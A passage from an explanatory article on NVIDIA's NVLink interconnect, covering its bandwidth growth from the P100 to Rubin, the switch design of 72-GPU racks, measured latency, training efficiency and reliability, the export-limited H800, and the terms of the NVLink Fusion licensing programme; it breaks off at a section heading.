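# NVIDIA NVLink from P100 to Blackwell, and NVLink Fusion

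## What is NVLink, and how did it become eleven times faster between the P100 and Blackwell?

NVLink is a wired connection that NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, designed to move data between processors working on the same computation. Most of these processors are GPUs, chips that began as graphics hardware and now train and run most AI models. NVIDIA released the first version in 2016 with the P100, a GPU for data centres, and has built a faster version for each main GPU design since. A P100 can exchange 160 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with its neighbours over NVLink. A GPU of the Blackwell generation, introduced in 2024, can exchange 1,800 GB/s, 11.25 times as much. NVIDIA owns the design and, apart from some IBM machines, limited NVLink to its own chips until 2025.

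### Why a split model needs a fast connection

The largest AI models do not fit in the memory of one GPU, so engineers spread them over several. In the talk *Co-Packaged Silicon Photonics Switches for Gigawatt AI Factories*, NVIDIA networking executive Shainer (2025) names three ways to divide the work. In data parallelism, every GPU holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the training examples. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a group of consecutive layers and passes its results to the next GPU. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across GPUs, so the GPUs must exchange data at every layer.

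GPUs that split a layer between them have to exchange results because each computes only part of the answer. Most of a layer's work is multiplying a row of numbers, x, by a large table of weights, W. If two GPUs each hold half of the table, one computes x₁W₁ and the other x₂W₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the matching halves of x. The model needs the sum, xW = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The GPUs can't leave the addition until the end, because the model next applies a function such as "replace negative numbers with zero", and applying that to the two parts separately can give a different answer from applying it to their sum. So they swap partial results and add them before starting the next layer. In training, they exchange results again when they work back through the layers to calculate how to adjust the weights. In a chatbot, they do so for every fragment of text the model generates. Engineers can divide the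 tables in ways that need fewer exchanges, but every layer still needs some.

Mixture-of-experts models add less regular traffic. They send each fragment of text through only a few specialised sub-networks, which sit on different GPUs. The model selects these sub-networks as it runs, which produces frequent bursts between all pairs of GPUs, according to *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, an NVIDIA technical blog post reposted by its partner WWT. In all these cases, a GPU waiting for data may have nothing to compute. Shainer's profile of a large training run shows whole stretches of such waiting, and he warns that average network use is a poor guide to how fast the network needs to be.

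Before NVLink, GPUs in one machine exchanged data over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between a computer's main processor, the CPU, and its devices. By 2016 a full-width PCIe slot moved 16 GB/s in each direction, while a P100 read its own memory at 720 GB/s. *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that*, a technical history by Finn, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, gives the ratio as one forty-fifth. NVIDIA's software had let programs treat a neighbouring GPU's memory as if it were local since 2011, but access was much slower. The first NVLink offered 80 GB/s in each direction, which raised the ratio to one ninth.

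### Scale-up and scale-out

Engineers call NVLink a scale-up network. Finn explains that the term comes from buying servers, where a customer who needs more computing can get a bigger machine (scale up) or more machines (scale out). A scale-up network connects a group of processors so that each can read and write the others' memory directly. A scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins many such groups into a cluster, with data passing through network cards.

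Neither kind can simply replace the other. NVIDIA left several functions that general networks need out of NVLink, including end-to-end retry (resending lost data across the whole route) and the reordering of packets that arrive out of sequence. It used the space this saved for more ports. NVLink also has a shorter reach. Finn puts the reach of plain copper cable at about two metres when a pair of wires carries 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s), and about one metre at 200 Gb/s. Amplifiers or optical fibre extend the reach but use more power, in a rack where powering and cooling the processors is already difficult. Scale-up networks have therefore mostly stayed within one rack so far.

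Over its short range, NVLink gives each GPU in NVIDIA's newest racks 1,800 GB/s of bandwidth in each direction, nine times the 200 GB/s of the scale-out network. Engineers therefore try to keep the layer-by-layer exchanges of tensor parallelism inside the NVLink group and use the scale-out network for traffic that is less frequent or can overlap with computation.

### What the speed is worth: all-reduce

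The adding step described above is an all-reduce, in which every processor contributes numbers and receives the sum. Data-parallel training also needs this operation. According to NVIDIA, each GPU processes its own part of a batch of examples and computes local gradients, which indicate how to change the model's parameters. An all-reduce combines these gradients, and every GPU then applies the same change.

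A common method arranges the GPUs in a ring. If eight GPUs each have 1 GB of numbers to add together, each GPU divides its gigabyte into eight pieces of 125 MB. In the first step, every GPU sends one piece to its right-hand neighbour, which adds it to its own corresponding piece and sends the running total on in the next step. After seven steps, each GPU holds one finished piece, summed over all eight GPUs. Seven more steps carry the finished pieces round the ring until every GPU has all of them. Each GPU has then sent 14 pieces, or 2 × 7/8 × 1 GB = 1.75 GB.

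A GPU sends and receives at the same time, so the speed in one direction determines how long the operation takes. NVIDIA's H100 GPU, released in 2022, supports PCIe 5.0, which carries about 63 GB/s each way over a full-width 16-lane (x16) slot. At that speed, the operation takes about 28 milliseconds. Fourth-generation NVLink on the same GPU carries 450 GB/s each way and takes 3.9 milliseconds. On Blackwell, NVLink carries 900 GB/s each way and takes 1.9 milliseconds.

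Those times matter because the operation repeats after every training step. A model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, has 14 GB of gradients to sum each time. At the same rates, summing them takes 0.39 seconds over PCIe 5.0 and 0.027 seconds over Blackwell's NVLink. These figures assume full speed throughout and no delay between the operation's fourteen communication steps, so real programs take longer, though software can hide part of the wait by sending early gradients while the GPU computes later ones. Each communication step has a fixed delay, and when the messages are small enough, these delays take longer than transferring the data.

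### How NVIDIA counts, and where the eleven-fold gain came from

NVIDIA states NVLink speeds as bidirectional bandwidth, the sum of both directions. A Blackwell GPU's 1,800 GB/s is 900 GB/s out and 900 GB/s in. Network equipment makers usually quote one direction, in bits, so it is easy to be off by a factor of two or eight when comparing NVLink and network speeds.

The figure itself follows from how the wires are grouped. A lane is one pair of wires that carries data in one direction. A link is a bundle of lanes in both directions, and a GPU has several links. So:

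bandwidth per GPU in GB/s = lane rate in Gb/s × lanes per direction ÷ 8 × links × 2

Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes, and multiplying by 2 counts both directions. For the P100, this gives 20 × 8 ÷ 8 × 4 × 2 = 160 GB/s. Finn's history lists the inputs for all five generations, and the second-to-last column shows lanes multiplied by links.

| Generation | GPU and year | Lane rate (Gb/s) | Lanes per direction in a link | Links per GPU | Lanes per direction per GPU | Bandwidth per GPU (GB/s) |
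|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink 1 | P100, 2016 | 20 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 160 |
| NVLink 2 | V100, 2017 | 25 | 8 | 6 | 48 | 300 |
| NVLink 3 | A100, 2020 | 50 | 4 | 12 | 48 | 600 |
| NVLink 4 | H100, 2022 | 100 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 900 |
| NVLink 5 | B200 (Blackwell), 2024 | 200 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 1,800 |

When bandwidth is counted per link, NVLink 2 gained from having 50% more links and 25% faster lanes. NVLink 3 and NVLink 4 gained only from adding links, because each link still carried 50 GB/s, as in NVLink 2. NVLink 5 has the same 18 links as NVLink 4, so its entire gain comes from faster lanes.

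Nearly all of the improvement came from faster signalling. Between the P100 and Blackwell, the lane rate rose tenfold, from 20 to 200 Gb/s, while the number of lanes per GPU went from 32 to 36, so total bandwidth rose by a factor of 10 × 36/32, or 11.25. NVIDIA also added links, but these did not require additional wires, because it halved the lanes in each link when it doubled the lane rate on the A100 and again on the H100. As a result, an H100 has more links than a V100 but fewer lanes.

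NVIDIA had a physical reason to go that way. Fast signals have to leave a chip at its edge, and Finn estimates that the largest chip a factory can print has about 120 millimetres of edge. NVLink must share that edge with the connections to memory and to the CPU. A chip's computing power grows with its area, but its edge grows much more slowly.

NVIDIA's specifications list Blackwell under fifth-generation NVLink with at most 18 links per GPU, which makes 100 GB/s per link, so the increase in bandwidth came from faster lanes rather than more links. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers* instead attributes the same total bandwidth to two dies in one package, each with 18 links of NVLink 4.

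### Four voltage levels instead of two

The simplest way to send bits down a wire is to use a high voltage for 1 and a low voltage for 0. Engineers call this non-return-to-zero (NRZ) signaling. Each symbol carries one bit, so doubling the data rate means sending twice as many symbols per second. This raises the signal's frequency, and copper and its insulation absorb more of a signal at higher frequencies. The receiver can amplify what is left, but it also amplifies the noise.

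PAM4 (pulse amplitude modulation with four levels) uses four voltages to stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11, so each tick carries two bits and the data rate doubles at the same tick rate. But the voltages are only a third as far apart, so the receiver confuses them more often. Finn gives error rates of about one bit in ten thousand for PAM4 before correction and less than one in a trillion for NRZ. At these speeds, the PAM4 rate means millions of errors a second, too many to fix by resending. PAM4 links therefore send extra check data that the receiver uses to repair errors (forward error correction). The receiver has to collect a whole block before it can repair any of it, so every transfer takes slightly longer.

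Sources disagree about when NVLink adopted PAM4. The Next Platform says it was in NVLink 3, and that this explains the jump from 25 to 50 Gb/s per lane. Finn lists NVLink 3 as NRZ and NVLink 4 as the first with PAM4. NVIDIA's own material supports Finn. It describes NVLink 4 as running at 50 gigabaud (50 billion ticks per second) with PAM4, which gives 100 Gb/s per lane. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink4 NVSwitch at Hot Chips 34*, a report on the company's 2022 conference slides, also says the H100 generation introduced 50-gigabaud PAM4. On this account, the A100's lanes already ran at 50 billion ticks per second with one bit per tick, and the H100's ran at the same rate with two. Even The Next Platform's entry for NVLink 4 starts from 50 Gb/s "native" and adds PAM4 to reach 100. The mix-up may come from ordinary networking, where a 50 Gb/s lane normally uses PAM4, as NVIDIA's guide to its network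 cables shows.

### NVLink 6: both directions on the same wires

Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, has the sixth generation of NVLink, at 3,600 GB/s per GPU. NVIDIA now counts 36 links per GPU, twice as many as before, but says little about how it achieved this. The best explanation is in *Vera Rubin*, by the SemiAnalysis chip analysts Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026). They report that every pair of wires now carries data in both directions at once, while the tick rate, the number of voltage levels and the number of copper cables in the rack are unchanged.

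When both ends transmit on one pair, each receiver picks up the sum of the incoming signal and its own outgoing one. A circuit adds an inverted copy of the outgoing signal to cancel it, leaving the incoming one. Telephone engineers call this echo cancellation, and Gigabit Ethernet has used it since 1999, though Finn notes that it ticks nearly a thousand times more slowly. In NVLink 6 a tick lasts less than ten picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and the copy has to line up with the real signal to within a fraction of that. Chip designers already used the method over distances below five millimetres, and Chu and colleagues find it remarkable that NVIDIA made it work over a metre or more of copper.

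Doubling the bandwidth with the old signalling would have required about ten thousand copper cables at the back of NVIDIA's standard rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, the NVL72. The rack already has about five thousand, and they have been a source of failures. The new method tolerates less signal loss, however, so NVIDIA had to move to better circuit-board materials for the switches that connect the GPUs.

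NVIDIA also worked on reducing delay, which matters more than bandwidth for small messages. On Blackwell, after a GPU writes data into another GPU's memory, it waits for a barrier, which guarantees that the data has arrived, and then changes a flag that the receiving GPU keeps checking. Rubin replaces the barrier with what NVIDIA calls counted writes, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The article includes no figure for how much this reduces the delay.

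NVLink 6 is shipping in NVIDIA's Rubin racks, which the company began delivering in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *Rekordbevétel* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026). The racks brought in $20 billion that quarter, Shilov reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

NVLink was five times as fast as PCIe on the P100, about seven times as fast on both the H100 and Blackwell, and about 14 times as fast on Rubin. The ratio doubled with Rubin because NVLink's bandwidth doubled while the PCIe version stayed the same. But NVLink has not gained on the GPU's own memory since 2016. The P100 could read local memory nine times as fast as it could receive data over NVLink. The ratio is still nine on Blackwell, which has 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 900 GB/s of incoming NVLink bandwidth, and it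 is about twelve on Rubin, which has 22 TB/s and 1.8 TB/s. Programmers still have to care where they put their data, because a GPU reads its own memory much faster than another GPU's.

### NVLink-C2C: joining a CPU to a GPU

A GPU also has to exchange data with a CPU, which prepares its work and usually has more but slower memory. The first generations of NVLink carried this data in IBM's servers. Merritt's *What Is NVLink?*, NVIDIA's own introduction, gives Summit and Sierra as examples, two US government supercomputers from 2018 in which NVLink connected IBM's CPUs to NVIDIA's GPUs. When NVIDIA began making its own server CPU, Grace, it designed a separate chip-to-chip version, NVLink-C2C, which it now also licenses to other chipmakers.

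The Grace Hopper superchip pairs a Grace CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation in one module. C2C connects the two at 900 GB/s, counting both directions. The GPU's connection to other GPUs has the same bandwidth but uses separate wires, and a program can use both connections at once.

The connection differs from PCIe in cache coherence as well as speed. Processors keep copies of recently used data in caches, small fast memories on the chip. If the CPU changes a value while the GPU holds an old copy, the GPU may go on computing with the old one. Over PCIe, programmers usually deal with this by copying whole blocks of data from one memory to the other and making sure only one side works on them at a time. With coherence, the hardware tracks the copies, so a read by either processor returns the latest value. Grace and Hopper can then share one address space, which on the first version of the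 module covers 120 GB of CPU memory and 96 GB of faster GPU memory. The GPU can follow a reference into CPU memory and fetch only the bytes it needs, and a program whose data exceeds 96 GB can also use the CPU memory at up to 450 GB/s, compared with 63 GB/s over PCIe 5.0. This suits recommendation systems, which look up a few entries at a time in very large tables. Merritt gives a gain of up to four times over the same GPU with a conventional CPU, which is NVIDIA's own number and a best case.

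The two kinds of NVLink have little in common electrically. The GPU-to-GPU link must cross a rack, so it uses a few very fast lanes, and the receiver has to recover the timing from the data signal. C2C crosses a few centimetres at most, so it can use many slower, simpler wires and carry the timing signal on a separate wire. Each data wire runs at 40 Gb/s with two voltage levels. Each link has nine of these wires in each direction, and there are ten links, so the same formula gives 40 × 9 ÷ 8 × 10 × 2 = 900 GB/s.

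Simple wires save energy. Merritt quotes 1.3 picojoules per bit for NVLink as a whole, but Finn traces that figure to C2C alone. NVIDIA has published no energy figure for the GPU-to-GPU link. Finn estimates about 4 picojoules per bit, based on another company's similar circuits. At Blackwell's full speed, each GPU would use about 58 watts to move data off the chip.

C2C stayed at 900 GB/s on Blackwell and doubled to 1,800 GB/s with Rubin and its new CPU, Vera. In the Rubin NVL72 rack, C2C now also carries scale-out traffic. According to Chu and colleagues, the GPU there has no direct connection to the network cards, so this traffic crosses C2C to the CPU and then leaves over PCIe.

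## How do switches join 72 GPUs, and how much do programs gain?

How much of a GPU's NVLink bandwidth a program can use depends on what the links connect. In the DGX-1, the eight-GPU server that NVIDIA built around the P100, they ran directly from GPU to GPU. Each P100 had only four links to reach seven other GPUs, so NVIDIA split the GPUs into two groups of four, linked each GPU to the other three in its group, and used the fourth link to reach one GPU in the other group. Data for the remaining three GPUs had to pass through a GPU in between. Two directly connected GPUs had only one link between them, which carried 20 GB/s each way, a quarter of what a P100 could send over all four links.

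A GPU wired directly to its partners has to divide its links among them, so each partner's share shrinks as the group grows, even if each GPU has more links. NVIDIA still cites this as the weakness of four-GPU groups without a switch.

In 2018 NVIDIA put a switch chip, NVSwitch, between the GPUs. Every link from a GPU now ends at a switch, which forwards the data to whichever GPU needs it. A V100 could use all six of its links, 300 GB/s, to exchange data with any one GPU in its group. The switch doesn't increase a GPU's incoming bandwidth, so if seven GPUs send to the eighth at once, they have to share it.

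NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers needed six switch chips for the A100 but only four for the H100. With the H100, NVIDIA also designed switches that sit outside the server and join up to 256 GPUs. To limit cost and complexity, it let only half of the GPUs' bandwidth leave the server. NVIDIA reports 57.6 TB/s between the two halves of a 256-GPU cluster, which is half of the 115.2 TB/s that 128 GPUs could have used at 900 GB/s each.

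### The arithmetic of the 72-GPU rack

The Blackwell NVL72 gives every pair of GPUs full bandwidth again, in a group nine times the size of an H100 server. NVIDIA's *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion*, a set of slides, shows the layout. The rack has 18 trays with four GPUs each and nine trays with two switch chips each. A Blackwell GPU has 18 links and there are 18 switch chips, so each GPU runs one link to each chip. Each chip then needs 72 ports, one per GPU, and that is how many it has. A port carries 100 GB/s, counting both directions, which gives 7.2 TB/s per chip. The total for the rack comes out the same from either side:

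18 chips × 7.2 TB/s = 72 GPUs × 1.8 TB/s = 129.6 TB/s

NVIDIA rounds the rack's total NVLink bandwidth to 130 TB/s. A GPU sends data to another GPU by spreading it over all 18 of its links. Each switch chip forwards its share at 50 GB/s, and the shares add up to 900 GB/s at the receiving GPU. Every GPU is one switch away from every other, so programmers don't have to care which tray a GPU sits in. The rack has 72 × 18 links with four pairs of wires each, or 5,184 pairs, which accounts for the roughly five thousand copper cables at the back.

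A 73rd GPU would need a 73rd port on every switch chip, so a domain larger than 72 GPUs requires either switch chips with more ports or a second layer of switches.

### Adding numbers inside the switch

Since the H100 generation, the switches have contained small arithmetic units that can add numbers as they pass through. NVIDIA calls this system SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol), and it is used mainly for the all-reduce.

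In the earlier example of eight GPUs in a ring, each GPU divided its data into eight pieces and sent 14 pieces in total. With SHARP, each GPU handles one piece. It requests the sum of that piece from the switch, which fetches the piece from all eight GPUs, adds them up and returns the total. The GPU then writes the total back once, and the switch copies it to all eight GPUs. Overall, each GPU sends nine pieces (eight for the switch to add and one finished total) and receives nine.

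SHARP reduces the number of pieces each of N GPUs sends from 2(N − 1) to N + 1. This cuts traffic by about a third with eight GPUs (from 14 pieces to 9) and by almost half with 72 (from 142 to 73). NVIDIA counts sends and receives together and rounds slightly, which gives 4N operations per GPU without SHARP and 2N + 2 with it. It calls this approximately a halving, which is fair for a 72-GPU rack but somewhat generous for an eight-GPU server.

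NVIDIA's slides list 260 TB/s for all-reduce on the Blackwell rack, twice the bandwidth of its physical links. This is probably because SHARP lets the rack perform all-reduce as fast as a network with double the bandwidth.

### Rubin, larger domains and the "800x" claim

Rubin's rack total is also 260 TB/s, but in this case the figure is the actual bandwidth of the links. The rack still holds 72 GPUs, each now with 3.6 TB/s. NVIDIA's slides call this rack NVL144 because the company then counted the two dies in each GPU separately. The slides also show a later design with 1,500 TB/s. NVIDIA's *How XPUs Meet a World-Class AI Factory* mentions future domains of up to 1,152 accelerators, 16 times the present number. It also mentions co-packaged optics, which puts the converters between electrical and optical signals in the same package as the chip. Fibre would allow longer links than copper does.

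| System | GPUs in the domain | Speed between two GPUs, one way | Total bandwidth of all GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 (P100) | 8 | 20 GB/s, direct neighbours only | 1.28 TB/s |
| DGX A100 | 8 | 300 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| DGX H100 | 8 | 450 GB/s | 7.2 TB/s |
| NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 900 GB/s | 130 TB/s |
| NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1,800 GB/s | 260 TB/s |

NVIDIA has described the Blackwell rack's 130 TB/s as 800 times the first generation, but that compares 72 GPUs with a single P100 (130,000 ÷ 160 ≈ 810). The rack has about 100 times the bandwidth of a whole DGX-1, partly because it has nine times as many GPUs. Bandwidth per GPU grew by a factor of 11.25. The one-way speed between two particular GPUs grew more, from 20 to 900 GB/s (a factor of 45), because the switches let a program use all of a GPU's links at once.

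### Serving a model from 72 GPUs instead of eight

A company that runs a chatbot can use the same GPUs to serve many users slowly or a few users quickly. Engineers plot this tradeoff as a curve, with tokens per second for each user on one axis and total tokens per second per GPU on the other. A token is a word or part of a word.

NVIDIA has published such curves for the GB300 NVL72 and for eight-GPU servers with the B300, a GPU of the same generation. Each GPU has 1.8 TB/s of NVLink in both systems, so the comparison varies the domain size while keeping the link speed fixed. Both systems ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At 70 to 100 tokens per second per user, NVIDIA found that the GB300 NVL72 produced more than ten times as much output per GPU as the B300 server.

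The rack also pairs its GPUs with Grace CPUs over NVLink-C2C, while B300 servers normally use x86 CPUs over PCIe, and NVIDIA allows the rack's GPUs to draw more power. These differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of ten. A better reason for caution is that NVIDIA states the figure only for the middle of the curve. The gap should narrow at the slow end, where large batches give each GPU enough computation to hide its communication, and at the very fast end, where so few users share the system that there is little work to spread over more than eight GPUs. In an earlier comparison of the same kind, between the GB200 NVL72 and eight-GPU B200 servers, NVIDIA reported a gain of "up to 3x".

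A calculation by engineers at DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the model, helps explain why the gain can be so large. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) considers a mixture-of-experts model with one expert (a specialised sub-network) on each GPU and 32 tokens per GPU at a time. Each token travels to nine experts and back as about 7,000 numbers, with one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, which adds up to 6 MB per layer. Moving that data takes 121 microseconds (µs) over a 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) InfiniBand card and 6.7 µs over NVLink in an NVL72. The model has 61 layers, and each takes twice that time under DeepSeek's method of alternating two batches. Communication alone would therefore limit each user to 67 tokens per second over InfiniBand, compared with about 1,200 over NVLink.

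Zhao and colleagues call the second number purely theoretical, and it leaves out every fixed delay. But it shows that once the experts spread beyond one eight-GPU server, the traffic between servers has to use the slow network, whereas the rack can keep 72 GPUs on the fast one.

### The delay on small messages

Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026), in *Every μs Matters*, measured NVLink's fixed delays on an NVL72 rack of GB200 GPUs. When one GPU writes to another, the data becomes visible in the second GPU's cache after 0.792 µs. A link running at 900 GB/s could move about 700 kilobytes in that time, so for much smaller messages the delay is nearly all of the transfer time. An all-reduce needs at least one such write, plus two round trips between a GPU's cores and its own cache at 0.306 µs each, so it takes at least 0.792 + 2 × 0.306 = 1.404 µs, however many GPUs take part.

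NVIDIA's standard software was far from that limit. Its ring method took 11.0 µs for a small all-reduce on four GPUs. Many faster methods still use barriers, at which each GPU waits for a signal from all the others, and each barrier takes more than 1 µs. Shen and colleagues found ways to avoid barriers. In one, the sender packs a flag into the same 16-byte write as the data, and the receiver checks for the flag. This halves the useful bandwidth, which hardly matters when the message is tiny.

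The new methods cut the 11.0 µs to 2.37 µs on the same hardware. Whole programs gained less. When several language models processed long prompts, the time between tokens fell by 7 to 13% on four GPUs and by 9 to 11% on eight. Here too, performance worsened as GPUs were added. The best method came within about 7% of the limit on two GPUs but took roughly 70% longer than the limit on 64. Most of the researchers work for NVIDIA, but they have released their code, so others can repeat the tests.

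### Training inside the rack

*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent test, with eight authors at European universities and research centres and one at NVIDIA. The researchers built a benchmark that sends the messages of a training run but replaces the calculations with pauses. They set the length of each pause from the peak speeds on the GPU's datasheet.

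In a GB300 NVL72, data-parallel training on 32 to 64 GPUs reached 80 to 85% of the throughput that perfect scaling would give. An eight-GPU A100 server stayed above 99%. On supercomputers that join small groups of GPUs over a scale-out network, the figure in some cases fell below 50% at 64 GPUs. NVLink therefore helps a great deal at this size, but communication can still slow a program down. Raffi and colleagues suspect that the NVL72 loses efficiency because Blackwell GPUs finish their calculations so quickly that there is little time to run an all-reduce alongside them. Two other ways of dividing the work, which rely less on exchanges among all GPUs at once, kept their efficiency as the number of GPUs grew.

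The pauses probably make the rack look worse than it is. Raffi and colleagues ran a real training program on one node of LUMI, a supercomputer with AMD GPUs, where it took about 2.5 times as long as in their emulation. Real calculations take longer than the datasheet implies, which leaves more time for communication to run alongside them.

### The H800, a GPU with less NVLink

US export controls created the opposite test, in which GPUs had slower NVLink but nearly the same computing power. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China any chip that reached two thresholds, one for computing power and the other for data transfer to other chips. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both. The transfer threshold was 600 GB/s, exactly the NVLink speed of the A100. NVIDIA cut the A100's NVLink speed to 400 GB/s and called the result the A800, which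 it could sell in China without a licence. It then made the H800 by cutting the H100's NVLink speed from 900 to 400 GB/s. In October 2023 the department dropped the transfer threshold and based the rule on computing power and computing power per unit of chip area, so both products then needed licences.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Their nominal NVLink speed was 200 GB/s each way, of which Zhao and colleagues could achieve about 160 GB/s, or 80%. NVIDIA describes its own communication library as near the theoretical maximum but doesn't give a percentage. Each GPU also had an InfiniBand card that delivered about 40 GB/s in practice, so NVLink was only about four times as fast as InfiniBand. On an H100 with the same card, the nominal ratio is nine.

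DeepSeek designed the model and its training around the slower links. During training it avoided tensor parallelism, which was inefficient over those links, and overlapped communication with computation as far as it could.

DeepSeek's most unusual change was to the model itself. V3 sends each token to eight of 256 experts. In DeepSeek's example, the 256 experts are spread across eight servers, with 32 on each. If a token's eight experts were all on different servers, its data would cross InfiniBand eight times. DeepSeek restricted the choice to experts on at most four servers, so the data crosses InfiniBand at most four times, and NVLink passes it on to the right GPUs inside each server.

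The GPUs had to manage this forwarding themselves, which occupied up to 20 of the 132 groups of cores on each H800 during training. Zhao and colleagues asked hardware makers for dedicated circuits to do this instead.

The cut clearly made DeepSeek's work harder, but DeepSeek still built a leading model. It is less clear how much time the cut added, because Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the training on H100s. A mixture-of-experts model also offers more room for such workarounds, because developers can restrict which experts each token uses, whereas a dense model uses all of its parameters for every token.

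### How often NVLink fails

One faulty link can stop a job that spans hundreds of GPUs, so the real gain depends on reliability as well as speed. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) examines 855 days of logs from Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer. Its 848 Ampere GPUs (the A100 generation) recorded 2,987 NVLink errors, about one every seven hours across the system. Most did no visible harm; NVLink checks each packet and resends damaged ones, and errors can also occur on links that no job is using. The study found only 35 jobs that ran into an NVLink error, of which 23 failed.

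Delta's newer H100-generation GPUs had no NVLink errors in the early results. This is weak evidence in their favour, because the GPUs were still early in their deployment and ran at about 20% utilisation.

The Blackwell record is shorter and looks worse. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the cluster-management software company Lablup, covers 504 B200 GPUs in eight-GPU servers over 55 days. NVLink errors caused five of the 17 failures, or 29%, compared with 1.7% in ByteDance's clusters. Lablup warns that the two shares aren't directly comparable, because it left out several kinds of fault that ByteDance counted, such as lost network cards. But removing those faults from ByteDance's list raises its NVLink share only to about 2.6%. The difference is probably real for this cluster, although five failures are too few to estimate its size reliably.

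Five failures also amount to only one for every 15 years of GPU time. At that rate, a group of 72 GPUs would have an NVLink failure about every 11 weeks. An NVL72 could fail more often, because it sends its NVLink traffic through thousands of cables that an eight-GPU server doesn't need. To make such faults less disruptive, NVIDIA designed its newer rack so that operators can service a switch tray while the rest of the rack keeps running.

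## What does NVLink Fusion let other chipmakers do, and on what terms?

NVLink Fusion is NVIDIA's programme for putting other companies' processors into racks that NVIDIA designed for its own processors. A chipmaker can use it to connect its CPU to NVIDIA's GPUs, or to connect its AI accelerators (XPUs) to one another through NVIDIA's switches. NVIDIA launched the programme in May 2025 with eight partners (NVIDIA, 2025). More have joined since, but as of early December 2026 all the accelerators announced for it were still in development.

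### Earlier licences

IBM was the first outside company to build NVLink into a processor. Its POWER8 had experimental ports for the first version, and its POWER9 used NVLink 2 in the Summit and Sierra supercomputers. According to The Next Platform, this took little extra work because IBM's own ports already ran at 25 Gb/s per lane, the same rate as NVLink 2, so IBM only had to add NVIDIA's protocol. IBM then left NVLink out of its next processor, Power10. The Next Platform says IBM could certainly have included it, and blames IBM and NVIDIA's failure to agree on how to build the next generation of US government supercomputers together. AMD won those contracts.

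In 2022 NVIDIA opened NVLink-C2C, its CPU-to-GPU link, to outside chip designers. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces NVLink Fusion* pointed out that three years later nobody had publicly announced a chip that used it. Processors take years to develop, though, so some may have been under way. The CPU half of NVLink Fusion continues that offer under a new name, while the accelerator half was new.

### Connecting a custom CPU

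A company that wants its CPU to work with NVIDIA's GPUs licenses the C2C design and builds it into its own chip. NVIDIA's slides show the C2C circuits attached to the CPU's internal network through ports that use CHI, a protocol from the chip designer Arm for keeping caches consistent. The CPU then takes the place of NVIDIA's Grace or Vera and shares memory with the GPU as they do. The CPU and GPU each keep their own rules about the order in which reads and writes take effect.

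The CPU itself never touches the rack's NVLink network. Its GPUs connect to the switches, as they do in NVIDIA's own racks.

### Connecting a custom accelerator

NVIDIA supplies accelerator designers with a finished chiplet, a small die that contains the NVLink circuits, which they put in the same package as their compute die. ServeTheHome reported that NVIDIA was not licensing NVLink 5 for others to implement, although The Next Platform described the launch as a licence for NVLink port designs. NVIDIA's later drawings are consistent with ServeTheHome's report.

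Suppose a program on one XPU needs data from another XPU's memory. The compute die sends a read request, in a format similar to CHI, to the chiplet over UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express), an open standard for connecting dies within a package. The chiplet translates the request into NVLink packets and sends them to a switch, which forwards them to the second XPU's chiplet. That chiplet translates the request back and passes it to the second compute die, and the data returns by the same route.

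The chiplet also handles writes, atomic operations (which read and change a value in one uninterruptible step) and the sums that NVIDIA's switches can compute as data passes through them. Designers can let only the XPU's copy engines reach other XPUs' memory, or give its processing cores direct access. Using only the copy engines is presumably less work, but direct access lets a program fetch a few bytes without setting up a copy.

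NVIDIA offers 3.6 TB/s of NVLink 6 bandwidth to each of up to 72 XPUs, the same as its own Rubin GPUs get. In its September 2026 announcement with the chip company d-Matrix, NVIDIA gives the figure as 3 TB/s per XPU and doesn't explain the difference.

NVIDIA also supplies the software that assigns memory addresses, sets up routes through the switches and diagnoses faults. Its communication library, NCCL, gets an extra layer for the custom chip. The chip's maker still has to write the driver and the software that runs computations on the chip.

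So a licensee can build C2C into its own silicon but can get rack-scale NVLink only as NVIDIA's chiplets, switches and software. NVIDIA's launch announcement and technical posts contain no prices for any of these.

### How the terms changed

At launch, a customer could replace NVIDIA's CPU or NVIDIA's GPU, but not both. ServeTheHome considered this a licensing rule with no technical basis, because the GPU or the chiplet handles the entire NVLink connection without involving the CPU. XPU.pub's *Nvidia Offers NVLink a la Carte* inferred that the rule was meant to guarantee NVIDIA some revenue from every system.

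The rule lasted about three months, until NVIDIA described Fusion in August 2025 as suitable for a custom CPU, a custom XPU or both together. mashdigi's *NVIDIA explains that NVLink Fusion is not limited to NVIDIA products* reported the same from that month's Hot Chips conference, but noted that NVIDIA had not yet specified how two outside processors would connect to each other. The original rule would have made Fusion much less useful to large cloud companies, its obvious customers, because some of them design both kinds of chip.

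The clearest case is Amazon Web Services (AWS), which announced in December 2025 that its next accelerator, Trainium4, would use NVLink 6 in racks with AWS's own Graviton CPUs and network cards. Such a rack would need no NVIDIA processor, but ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Tapped for Future AWS Trainium4 Deployments* notes that NVIDIA could still sell AWS the chiplets and switches.

### Buying the network from a competitor

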